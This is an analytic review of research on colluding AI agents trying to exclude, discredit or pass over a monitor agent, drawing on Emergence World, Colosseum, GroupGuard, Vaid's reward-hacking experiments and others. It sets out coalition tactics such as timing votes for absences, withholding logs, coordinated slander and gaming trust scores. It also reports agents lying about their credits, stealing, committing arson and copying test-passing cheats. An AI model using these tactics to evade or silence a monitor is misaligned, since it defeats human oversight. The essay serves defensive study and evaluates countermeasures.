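*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town in which AI agents govern themselves and can expel a member by a 70 percent vote, but it gives two versions of the rule. The constitution the researchers wrote for the agents requires the support of 70 percent of all agents and counts the proposer as a supporter. The description of the platform instead refers to a vote among the eligible agents present at the town hall. If the threshold applies only to those present, a coalition could expel an agent with fewer votes when other agents are absent.

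If the threshold applies to all ten agents, expelling a member takes seven votes, and four agents can prevent it by voting against it or being absent. A, B and C need support from only four of the other six agents to expel the monitor, while the monitor needs all six to expel A, because A, B and C will vote against it.

Suppose each of those six agents is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. The group then expels the monitor with a probability of 22/64, or about 34 percent, and A with a probability of 1/64, or less than 2 percent. With a simple majority of six votes, the figures would be about 66 and 11 percent. Raising the threshold to 70 percent roughly halves the monitor's risk of expulsion but cuts A's risk to about a seventh.

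Real votes aren't random, and the six would presumably turn against A if they saw proof of the false test results. But with a fourth colluder, even proof wouldn't be enough, because four opposing votes protect any member of the coalition.

If only the agents present count, attendance can matter more than persuasion.

| Agents present | Votes needed to expel | Votes needed to prevent expulsion |
|---|---|---|
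| 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

A, B and C need only one more vote when five agents attend and none when four attend, even if the fourth is the monitor and votes against its own removal. The coalition could wait until the other agents are busy.

### Blocking without a majority

How many agents it takes to block the monitor depends on who holds what the monitor needs. If A, B and C have the only copies of their own test logs, their three refusals are enough to block it, and the monitor's good relations with the other six don't help. If D reviewed one of A's changes and kept the log, the coalition needs D to refuse too. The incomplete ostracism in the 2006 simulations matters here because a single remaining contact may keep an agent connected, whether it is a cheat or a monitor.

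Responsibility for blocking is easier to trace than responsibility for an expulsion, because seven agents share the expulsion vote, while only three ignored the requests for logs.

Peer enforcement weakens this safeguard because, when agents are supposed to cut off anyone that breaks a norm, refusing to answer looks like good conduct. Agent A could justify its silence by accusing the monitor of an offence, and an outsider would have to investigate the accusation before finding the silence suspicious. If agents weren't supposed to cut off offenders, the group would at least expect A to explain its silence.

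### Power and removal in Emergence World

Emergence World gave agents the formal power to expel one another for 15 days. Akkil and colleagues ran five parallel worlds of ten agents each. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Roles and starting conditions were the same in every world. The agents had more than 120 tools, lasting memories and access to live news and weather. They constantly lost energy and needed credits to restore it. They could earn credits by presenting their achievements to their peers.

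An agent died if its energy reached zero or if a vote removed it. A separate AI agent, invisible to the residents, carried out whatever proposals passed, including removals. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

The table combines the paper's survival figures with the crime counts in Emergence AI's own summary, *Emergence World*. All of these figures come from one representative run of each world.

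| World | Agents alive at the end | Voting | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 26 proposals, about 73% in favour | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | Most active, about 55% in favour | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | A few proposals, most votes in favour | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | No votes | 2 |

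Some of these figures are uncertain. The Gemini percentage comes from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*, which reports that voters rejected 27 percent of the 26 proposals. The 27 percent is probably the share of votes against, since Gizmodo also describes Claude's 98 percent as the share of proposals that passed. For the mixed world, Akkil and colleagues put approval just below 55 percent, while the company puts it between 55 and 85 percent. Akkil and colleagues also count 237 explicit violations there, compared with the company's count of 352 crimes.

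#### The only removal described

Akkil and colleagues do not name any agent that was voted out. Emergence AI describes one case, in which an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after governance and relationships had broken down. Mira wrote in its diary that the vote was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

The company doesn't say which world this was. Each world had a Mira, but all ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini worlds, and the GPT-5-mini agents never voted. That leaves the Grok world, which lasted about four days, and the mixed world, which is more likely. But the company ran each configuration several times, so the removal may have happened in a run that the table doesn't cover.

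If it was the mixed world, Mira ran on Gemini and committed 102 of the 237 violations, so it was hardly an honest agent. Its role did resemble monitoring in one respect, because it was instructed to study the other agents' behaviour and publish analyses that identified them by name. But neither account connects the removal with anything Mira had published, and Mira voted for its own removal, which makes this a poor example of a group silencing a critic.

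Neither account reports the expulsion of an honest agent. Akkil and colleagues released the records of votes and proposals, so a researcher could count the removal proposals and check whether any targeted an agent that had filed a complaint. Even a few such proposals would be more direct evidence for the third premise than the published results.

#### Groups that approve almost nothing or almost everything

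Agents in the mixed world had a strong reason to expel Flora, another agent that ran on Gemini. Flora committed 114 of the 237 violations and kept burning down buildings, but neither account describes a vote to remove it. A removal proposal with typical support, about 55 percent of votes, would have fallen well short of the 70 percent threshold. Such a threshold can keep a serious offender in place even if nobody organises to defend it.

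The Claude agents had the opposite problem. They ratified twelve measures on the first day, each needing six votes besides the proposer's, and by the second day they had approved every proposal. In such a group, A, B and C might be able to expel a monitor with little more than a plausible proposal. But voting to remove a colleague is different from voting for a tax, and these agents never removed anyone.

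Some of their measures could still have harmed a monitor. An "inaction tax" took credits from stagnant agents, and another measure gave agents trust scores. Under the constitution the experimenters supplied, agents without tangible results would already lose their influence over how the town shared its resources. A monitor that spends its days reading logs might look stagnant under such rules. Because agents need credits to stay alive, such a tax could eventually kill the monitor without a vote on its removal, even if the tax's supporters didn't intend that.

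A coalition could also try to buy the votes it lacks. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals across all five worlds. In one, two agents in the Grok world traded votes, and in the other, an agent in the mixed world received credits for its vote but publicly rejected the deal and returned them. Attempts to pay an agent to harm or pressure a third party never succeeded. This suggests that A, B and C would find votes hard to buy, although a more capable coalition might be better at keeping its promises.

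The effect of the 70 percent threshold also changed as the mixed world's group shrank. With three agents left, expulsion required all three votes, so an agent that could vote on its own removal couldn't be expelled against its will. The survivors approved a proposal to create a fourth agent, Lux, and prepared a welcome letter for it. With four members, three votes would have been enough to expel any one of them. Lux never appeared, even though the town hall had marked the proposal as implemented, so a passed vote doesn't by itself prove that a group's membership has changed.

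#### Punishment without a vote

Agents in Emergence World often punished one another directly. On the first day in the Grok world, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, which immediately hit back. About an hour later, that world's Flora threatened Anchor, saying "tax evaders pay first", and five minutes afterwards it stole Anchor's credits. Flora described the threat as enforcement, but it profited from the theft. Akkil and colleagues don't say whether Anchor owed any tax.

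An honest agent can also damage its own standing by retaliating. Kade, which ran on Claude, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. In the mixed world, after Flora had twice burned down both Kade's home and the library, Kade threatened Flora once and used the theft tool against it twice. Those were its only violations in 4,122 actions. Akkil and colleagues treat the episode as an example of an agent adopting the norms of those around it. A coalition could also have truthfully accused Kade of these violations in a removal vote. A monitor that retaliated against A would take the same risk.

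Peers may sometimes improve behaviour without expelling anyone. Violations made up 4.6 percent of actions by Grok agents in a world of their own, but only 0.4 percent in the mixed world. The rate for Gemini agents fell from 5.3 to 4.2 percent, while the rate rose from zero to 0.04 percent for Claude agents and from 0.4 to 0.5 percent for GPT-5-mini agents. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents, but a single run can't separate that effect from other differences between the worlds.

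The set-up encouraged some of the conflict. Agents had to maintain their influence, and the instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, though they also warned that violence was criminal. Anchor's role was to "manufacture productive conflict". The researchers also chose cheaper models instead of each company's best. The study is therefore good evidence that agents will punish and steal from one another under pressure, but weak evidence of how often agents in a company's payment software would do so.

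### A judge that mistook true reports for lies

Moving decisions from voters to a judge doesn't remove the danger if the judge is unreliable. Akkil and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for deception in all 70,489 recorded actions. They then compared each of its 81 flags with the record of credits, votes and other events.

The results were poor outside the Claude world. Of the 52 flags in the mixed, Gemini and Grok worlds, the audit confirmed 21 and rejected 14, and the other 17 involved claims that nobody could check. Some of the rejected flags were for offers to buy votes, which the judge had wrongly classified as deception, and others were for true reports of wrongdoing. One agent in the Gemini world complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. The records showed that Anvil had done both, but the judge marked the complaint as fabricated.

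Missing context may explain this error. The judge received actions in batches of 50, with only the first 300 characters of each description, so the theft that prompted a complaint could easily fall outside the batch, making the complaint look much like an invented one.

The researchers made these judgements only for analysis, and no sanctions depended on them. But suppose a company followed the graded scale of Idowu and colleagues and temporarily removed any agent that received three flags for deception. D notices that A's test results are false and tells five other agents. Akkil and colleagues note that a claim sent to five agents counts as five flags, so if the judge wrongly treats D's message as fabricated, D would be removed for a single true report, without the coalition having to vote. A might receive one flag for recording a false result, or none.

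Agents that could see the pattern would learn to keep quiet. An agent that never accuses anyone can't be flagged for a false accusation, so the penalty falls on the reporting that the company needs. Escalating sanctions make this worse, because each truthful report adds to the record used to justify the next, harsher penalty.

The judge did much better where an offence left a clear trace. It flagged every recorded use of the tools for punching, theft and arson, although this result doesn't measure how often it raised false alarms. A company could reduce the risk to D by checking an accusation against such records before penalising the accuser. In the payment-software example, the release system would show whether anyone had run A's tests.

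Checking complaints also protects the group from false ones. In the Gemini world, an agent filed a complaint denying that another agent, Spark, had committed any thefts, but the theft records contradicted it. If the company believed every complaint, A could file one against the monitor, but the company would lose D if it penalised every complaint that a judge disliked.

Records don't settle everything, since nobody could check 17 of the claims. They also can't expose a lie if nobody thinks to look for it. The Claude agents' world had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions of any world. In 18 messages, agents told their peers that they had no credits and would shut down without help, although records showed that they had unspent credits. Akkil and colleagues excluded from the count another 11 flags for false claims that agents had spread as part of openly declared experiments. An operator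 that looked only for violations of explicit rules would have considered this group entirely trustworthy.

### How permanent removal can discourage reports

Permanent debarment can make agents less willing to report, even though it looks like the strongest deterrent. Suppose A reviews D's work, and this help is worth 3 points a round to D. Exposing the false test results would bring D a one-time benefit of 15 points, because D would no longer have to repair the faults they cause. If a report removes A forever, D loses future help worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points at a discount factor of 0.9, so D does better to stay silent.

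If A is excluded for only five rounds, D loses 3 × (1 − 0.9⁵)/(1 − 0.9), or about 12 points. This is less than the 15 it gains, so D reports under the milder penalty but not under the harsher one. This holds only for an agent that weighs its own interests and can't easily replace A.

A severe penalty for the original offence can also give an agent more reason to attack the monitor. If A already faces permanent debarment for its false test results, it faces no further penalty if the supervisor discovers that it also tried to expel the monitor. A shorter removal for the false results, with permanent debarment reserved for attacks on a monitor, would give A a reason not to attack. Idowu and colleagues' scale allows for this, since it reserves the harshest sanction for severe or repeated violations.

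Even a permanent ban may not last. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could change a sanctioned agent slightly, for example by shifting 1 percent of its parameters, and redeploy it as a new agent with a clean record. A could then return within a day if its developer wanted it back.

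## Discrediting an agent or passing it over

A, B and C may be able to isolate the monitor by discrediting it or passing it over, without a vote or a sanction. The third premise then requires only that the coalition sway what other agents believe or use choices its members already have, rather than control a formal mechanism.

### How agents form beliefs about one another

An agent can judge a peer by its own dealings with that peer, by what others say, by a reputation score or by how far the peer departs from the majority. Language models seem to give the majority a lot of weight. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) placed one agent among six others and varied how many of them agreed. Conformity rose with the size of the majority, and it jumped when the majority grew from five to six, leaving no other dissenter. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that language models in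 groups moved toward their peers' choices more strongly than people did. When the majority was wrong, this could quickly erase the group's best answer. Both papers tested answers to tasks, not opinions about a peer. If the same pattern holds for such opinions, a single agent that defends the monitor could make a large difference.

A majority can also win while convincing few others. In *MADBench* (2026), three of five agents colluded on the same wrong answer in a debate, and the attack succeeded 28.3 percent of the time. Only 3.26 percent of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. Honest agents might likewise keep trusting the monitor and still lose whenever the group decides by vote.

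Reputation scores turn past behaviour into a number. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) gives each agent a score between 0 and 1, learned from its contributions to earlier answers, and uses the scores to combine the agents' outputs. Older systems, such as Beta Reputation, rely on ratings from others. Beta Reputation's basic estimate of an agent's reliability is the number of good ratings plus one, divided by the total number of ratings plus two. A monitor with 18 good ratings and no bad ones scores 19/20, or 0.95. If A, B and C each file six false complaints, the monitor's score falls to 19/38, or 0.5, although its work hasn't changed.

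Defences can also mistake an honest minority for a fault. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a detector that summarises the theme of a conversation and treats agents as more suspicious the further they depart from it. If nine agents are discussing release dates and the monitor keeps asking for missing test logs, the monitor would look the most suspicious. Persistence may count against it too. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) models attackers that insist on their incorrect reasoning and may be authoritative, persuasive and stubborn. A defence that looked only for stubbornness would confuse these attackers with an honest agent that keeps repeating a true warning.

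*Minority Sentinel* (2026) tries to separate them by looking at how each side argues. It extracts 22 features from the record of a debate and trains a classifier to decide when the minority should overrule the majority. Its designers distrust a majority when its members endorse one another without independent arguments while the minority holds its position and brings new evidence. A, B and C fit that description of a majority because they vouch for one another's changes, but the method helps the monitor only if the monitor can still obtain evidence.

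### How Colosseum measures a coalition's gain

Colosseum, a framework built by Nakamura and colleagues, contains the closest available test of discrediting. Its agents discuss a shared task over several rounds before each one acts. In its three settings, agents choose software tickets, run hospital departments or schedule meetings. In the ticket setting, each agent picks one ticket or none. The group scores more for completing important tickets efficiently and loses points when two agents pick the same one.

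Colosseum measures how much a coalition harms the group, as described in the first section, and also how the coalition's members fare compared with the other agents. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have received, given what the others chose, minus the reward it received. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members.

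Suppose A and B form a coalition in a group of four.

| Agent | Best reward available | Reward received | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The members' average regret is 1 and the average for the other two is 6, so the coalition advantage is 5. A and B could get a positive figure by luck, without plotting, so Nakamura and colleagues compare each result with a control group.

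### A private channel changes talk more than actions

Nakamura and colleagues' main experiment tested whether agents collude without being told to. They ran 19 models with a single public channel, then gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel as well. The instructions stayed the same and did not hint at collusion. With the private channel, 11 of the 19 models showed a higher coalition advantage than in the control runs. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the number rose to 15.

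An increase in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence that the private channel had an effect. If it had none, about half the models would still show an increase by chance, and 19 coin tosses produce 11 or more heads about a third of the time. The average increase in coalition advantage, 0.31, was also not statistically significant. The paper's appendix gives a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19 and a p-value of 0.248, far above the usual 0.05 threshold.

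The private channel had a clearer effect on conversation. A language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and the private channel raised the average rating by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a private channel reliably produces collusive communication but doesn't reliably produce gains from the agents' actions.

Even the result for conversation should be treated with caution. One of the paper's examples of unprompted collusion is a private message in which an agent claims a task, suggests what its partner might take and proposes that they avoid duplicates. This could be ordinary teamwork. Three people rated 36 of the conversations on three scales, and the judge's ranking agreed fairly well with theirs on the simplest scale (a correlation of 0.67) but less well on the other two (about 0.4). The design also cannot separate the effect of secrecy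 from the effect of having more room to talk.

One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show an effect on actions. Over 50 paired runs instead of ten, a private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers had picked this model for the extra runs because its first result was high, and they present the finding as exploratory.

If agents' talk changes more than their actions, that would be reassuring for most forms of exclusion, but less so for discrediting, which consists of talk. A, B and C could use a private channel to agree on a story about the monitor without coordinating their choice of tasks. However, the agents in this experiment discussed tasks, and the experiment didn't measure whether they attacked a colleague's reputation.

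### Agents that control what others need

Some agents have more power over their peers than others. In the hospital setting, department agents schedule patients, while one agent, the provisioner, moves supplies. Nakamura and colleagues instructed coalitions to pursue their own reward, either covertly or openly at the group's expense, or to sabotage the group regardless of the consequences for themselves.

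Coalitions that included the provisioner usually gained an advantage when they pursued their own reward. Their average regret was 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.2 to 0.32 for covert coalitions of departments alone. The group's overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as with honest agents, but rose to between 0.16 and 0.3 when coalitions with the provisioner tried to damage the group regardless of their own reward.

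In the payment-software group, an agent that assigns reviews or stores the test logs would correspond to the provisioner. If A held that role, it could leave the monitor with little to do without changing the number of releases. A supervisor who looked for collusion only in the group's results would then find nothing, because the measure from the first section detects a coalition only when it makes the group's results worse.

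Agents without such a role have to persuade others. Nakamura and colleagues tested three tactics in the ticket setting: presenting poor choices as helpful advice, claiming authority and trading favours. They conclude that persuasion generally helped the coalition and that helpful-sounding advice worked most consistently, but their averages are less clear. Across nine combinations of model and communication network, advice and claims of authority each lowered the coalition's regret in five, and favours lowered it in three. In the worst cases, regret more than doubled because colluders converged on the same ticket. Each average rests on only five runs, so it is safest to conclude that persuasion sometimes works.

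### Several agents repeat a lie about one

The scheduling experiment comes closest to exclusion. Agents had to find meeting times that suited the group. Nakamura and colleagues instructed several of them to broadcast the same false claim about one victim, for example that it was away on a trip all week. An agent that believes the claim has no reason to include the victim in its plans.

In most of the six kinds of network tested, belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of liars, but the group's total reward changed less. The supervisor of the payment-software group might therefore see a normal number of releases even though the other agents had stopped consulting the monitor.

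In another version, each liar chose a different victim. This reduced the group's total reward more but persuaded fewer agents. In networks where any two agents were at most two steps apart, honest agents could check a claim with their neighbours and often rejected it. A coalition that wants to isolate one monitor would choose the single-victim version, which is more convincing and harder to notice from the group's results.

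All the agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small, old model. The liars were instructed to lie, and their victim was an ordinary participant, not a monitor. The experiment shows that repeated lies can change what agents believe about a peer, but not that a coalition would choose to lie.

Checking claims helped a great deal. When Nakamura and colleagues gave every agent a record of the victim's true availability, which the liars couldn't alter, acceptance of the false claim fell from 8 cases in 40 to none in 40. The liars sent about as many messages as before. With only 40 cases, the true acceptance rate with the record could be as high as about 7 percent.

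This kind of record can refute a claim that the monitor is offline. To refute a claim that its alerts are worthless, the company would also need to record which alerts were correct and how many offences the monitor missed.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested an auditor in 40 paired runs of the ticket setting. They told a coalition to collude through a private channel, and in one run of each pair, the auditor, a language model, read that channel and reported any collusion on the public message board. Average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42, a statistically significant reduction. The auditor was in effect a monitor among colluding agents, but the coalition could only send messages and choose tickets, so it could not remove the auditor or cut off its access.

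### When false accusations work

Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested discrediting on its own in *GroupGuard*. They placed two attackers in a group of five and instructed them to undermine one honest member, whether or not it was right. In another version, the attackers rejected everything anyone outside their pair said. The groups answered questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and programming. For comparison, two attackers asserted false facts without coordinating. The table shows how often the group chose a wrong answer.

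| Model | False facts, no coordination | Discrediting one agent | Rejecting all outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.6% | 42.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.4% | 50.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4% | 47.8% | 54.4% |

Discrediting one agent did considerably more damage than uncoordinated lies in two of the models and made almost no difference in the third. The figures count wrong answers, so they don't show whether the other agents stopped trusting the target or were distracted by the quarrel. As in the scheduling experiment, the attackers were following instructions and the target was not a monitor.

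Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, found more resistance. In one of their games, agents meet in random pairs, and one of them can help the other at a loss to itself. No pair meets twice, so an agent helps only if it expects others to hear about it. After each meeting, the agent that was helped or refused sends everyone a message about the other. None of the four reasoning models ever helped without these messages, but with them, one helped every time and another 98 percent of the time.

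The researchers then added two colluders that praised each other, falsely criticised the honest agents and never helped anyone. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders. More capable agents compared the messages with their own experience, discounted the invented criticism and reduced their help to the colluders.

The difference may come from what the honest agents could check. In Zhu and colleagues' game, an agent that met a colluder saw the colluder refuse to help. In the scheduling experiment, an agent had little to check the lie against until it received the availability record. A, B and C would also be harder to detect than Zhu and colleagues' colluders if they treated the honest agents well.

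An honest agent's experience can even support the false accusation. Suppose the 50 or so false alarms in the first section's example are spread across all nine agents. Only A, B and C skipped tests, so all nine correct alerts concerned their changes, and every alert the other six agents received about their own work was false. When A tells these six that the monitor is useless, they have reason to believe it, because each has seen only false alarms. The supervisor could correct their view by showing them all 59 alerts.

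An agent may also spread an accusation without knowing anything about its target. In one case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher posed as an agent's owner, invented an emergency and accused a person of a serious offence. The agent emailed the accusation to its entire mailing list and tried to publish it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In that case a human deceived the agent and the victim was a person outside the group, but A could try the same trick by posing as the supervisor.

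### How a coalition can exploit trust scores

A trust score can give a few agents more influence than a majority. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten agents that must find the centre of a circle. Seven submit the right answer, and three malicious agents with high reputations submit a wrong one. If the group weights each answer by reputation, the three win once their average weight is more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times that of the others. Malicious agents can earn such reputations by working honestly on earlier tasks. A, B and C could do the same with a few months of good work, then use their standing to overrule the monitor when it matters.

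MiniRep therefore also checks each new answer. It combines agreement among the agents with a small language model's assessment of the content, looks for signs of manipulation, and limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. On a set of mathematics problems, MiniRep was right 61.95 percent of the time under attack, compared with 54.37 percent for the best alternative.

However, the study provides little evidence about slander, because none of its seven attacks is a false accusation against an honest agent. Four involve coordinated wrong answers or selective attacks by malicious agents, one involves building a reputation and then attacking on every task, and two involve small changes to an otherwise correct answer.

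Using agreement as a sign of quality also creates a problem for a monitor, whose most valuable reports contradict everyone else. Suppose a simpler system cut an agent's weight by 10 percent each time it disagreed with the group. After seven true warnings that the group rejected, the monitor would have less than half its original weight, so its eighth warning would be easier to reject. MiniRep's separate check of content could slow this loss of weight, but only if the checking model can identify the warning as true.

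Checks that don't depend on agreement among agents can work even when most of them are compromised. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) uses a language model's internal attention patterns to assess messages. In tests with groups of four agents, the method remained effective with up to three compromised, though slightly less so as their number grew. The attacks in these tests spread wrong answers, so a persuasive complaint about a monitor might be harder to identify.

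### Passing the monitor over

A coalition can raise another agent's score instead of lowering the monitor's. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for markets in which agents hire one another, considers colluders that use fake transactions to lift a member above the minimum reputation customers require. The design requires a locked deposit for each agent identity, so ten fake customers need ten deposits. It also gives more weight to the variety of customers than to the number of transactions, and it freezes a reputation for review if the pattern looks artificial. These measures are proposals, and *AGNT2* acknowledges that they offer less protection against a very rich attacker. A, B and C would not need deposits if their company let them rate one another's reviews for free.

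Agents may also favour their accomplices even when no scores are involved. In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, several models chose fellow saboteurs as reviewers in 29.2 to 38.5 percent of requests, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

The more often agents choose reviewers, the sooner a supervisor could notice that they are passing over the monitor. Suppose each agent picks one of the nine others to review each change. If A chose at random, it would have a (8/9)²⁰, or about 9 percent, chance of never picking the monitor in 20 changes. After 40 changes, the chance is less than 1 percent. If the 40 daily releases are spread evenly over the nine working agents, A alone needs nine days to make 40 choices, while A, B and C together need three. But the supervisor would have to know which agents to count together, and honest agents might avoid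 the monitor for other reasons, such as its speed. Assigning reviewers at random would take the choice away from the agents.

### Defences that cut off honest agents

Automated defences can mistakenly isolate an honest monitor that a coalition is trying to exclude. *BlindGuard* (2025) detects agents that behave unusually and removes their links in both directions, so a wrongly flagged monitor can neither read nor send messages. G-Safeguard, which is trained on labelled examples of attacks, also isolates flagged agents.

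Such systems have to balance the risk of keeping malicious agents against the risk of excluding honest ones. *Resilient Tracking with Strongly Malicious Agents* (2026) analyses agents that cut off any neighbour whose estimate differs from their own by more than a threshold. With a suitable threshold, the chance of mistaking a malicious neighbour for an honest one shrinks exponentially over time. But a threshold strict enough to remove every malicious agent may also remove honest ones.

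Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, measured how often this happens. They tested several defences on groups that worked in fixed rounds and on groups whose members acted whenever they were ready, as agents in many real groups do. Their own system, AcMAS, examines the internal activity of the language model behind each agent instead of the agent's messages. Two other papers report results for their own defences. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) used a group of 800 agents, 70 percent of them infected, and *DART* (2026) used 19 honest agents and three malicious ones.

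| Defence | Source of the figures | Honest agents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Xu and colleagues | 20–26% in fixed rounds, 45–50% otherwise |
| BlindGuard | Xu and colleagues | 30–35% in fixed rounds, 52–56% otherwise |
| AcMAS | Xu and colleagues | 4–6% in fixed rounds, 5–7% otherwise |
| Infection defence | *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* | Below 7.1% |
| DART | *DART* | 0 of 19 |

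The figures are not directly comparable because the attacks and groups differed. Xu and colleagues tested rivals to their own system, and the results for G-Safeguard and BlindGuard varied widely between runs. DART's perfect result is based on 19 honest agents, so the true error rate could be around 15 percent. DART also took 11 rounds to isolate one attacker that mixed honest work with sabotage.

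Even a low error rate matters if the defence runs often. If it checks the monitor once a day, with an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, the monitor has about an even chance of losing its connections within two weeks. The risk could be higher, since a monitor behaves differently from the agents around it and these averages don't give a separate error rate for monitors.

Some rules seem particularly likely to catch a monitor. *INFA-Guard* (2026) clears a flagged agent as a false alarm only if, among other things, it is far from known attackers in the communication network. A monitor has to be next to the agent it questions to do its job. If the defence has identified that agent as an attacker and also flags the monitor, the monitor can't meet this condition.

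A defence against discrediting could go wrong in a similar way. Tao and colleagues use three signs to identify the victim of a coordinated attack: it receives unusually many challenges, support for it falls sharply, and most of the challenges come from a few agents. Suppose the monitor, D and E all challenge A after discovering the false test results. A would show all three signs, so the defence could mistake it for the victim and treat its three accusers as suspects.

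Their system reduces this danger by testing suspects before isolating them. It gives them multiple-choice questions designed to tempt a malicious agent into revealing itself, and cuts an agent's outgoing links only if the test confirms the suspicion. In one comparison, this step raised detection accuracy from 63.4 to 83.2 percent, but that figure doesn't distinguish missed attackers from wrongly accused honest agents. Because the cut is permanent, a single automated judgement is a poor basis for it, given that the judge in Emergence World marked a true complaint as fabricated.

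Wrongly isolating a monitor may also be harder to notice than wrongly isolating another agent. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, five specialised agents each did a step that the others needed. Isolating suspects with G-Safeguard reduced the share of completed tasks from 96 to 68 percent, a drop an operator would probably investigate. If a defence isolates the monitor instead, releases continue as before and may even speed up.

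Xu and colleagues correct suspect agents instead of isolating them. Their method, AcMAS, builds a profile of normal internal activity from agents known to be working properly. When an agent's activity departs too far from this profile, AcMAS shifts it back toward normal while the agent rewrites its response. In their tests, this kept task completion at about 98 percent on average and cut the success rate of attacks to about 4 percent.

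Correcting a wrongly flagged monitor, though, could be worse than isolating it. The monitor would stay connected and keep sending its evening report, but AcMAS would have pushed its reasoning toward that of the agents it was supposed to check. The effect could resemble capture, even though no one in the coalition had tried to influence the monitor. A separate profile for monitors, built from examples of them correctly reporting wrongdoing, might reduce this risk.

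## Whether honest agents stay honest among colluding peers

A, B and C, the three agents that record false test results, don't need to exclude an agent that joins in or keeps quiet. Letting honest agents gradually start cheating may be easier for the coalition than excluding them, whereas the second premise assumes that exclusion is easier than the alternatives.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

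Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on conduct much like that of A, B and C. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the test. A cheating agent made the test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer. The experiments used 20,111 agents and six commercial models, but about four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

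In Vaid's experiment, agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of earlier submissions. An automatic check marked submissions as accepted if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file.

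| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect. In the previous section's conformity experiments, by contrast, agents gave way most often when everyone else agreed. Here a single precedent was enough, so A could start the spread without B or C.

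The first cheat may not require a coalition either. In teams whose file was still empty, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence included, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents with an empty file without it. A company that scores its agents on released changes may be sending them a similar message.

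Agents may copy the cheat because the mark of acceptance acts as permission, or simply because the cheat shows them a method that works. Vaid considers both explanations, and both probably play a part. Agents copied the same cheat much more readily when the file marked it as accepted than when the mark was different or missing, which supports the first explanation. But most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which permission does not explain.

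Cheating also spread through larger groups, though more slowly. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any marks. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Where the honest agents said nothing, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Vaid chose only the first cheater's position, so part of that gap may reflect other things neighbours had in common.

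The habit of cheating lasted only in some conditions. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty file. Among fresh agents that took over with only a predecessor's notes, 39 percent cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. A supervisor might therefore undo much of the coalition's influence by restarting the agents, provided the new agents can't see the old cheats.

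### Catching a cheat and warning against it

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission before the next agent saw it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the file included a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. A monitor that catches one agent cheating may therefore fail to protect later agents if they can still read the cheater's code.

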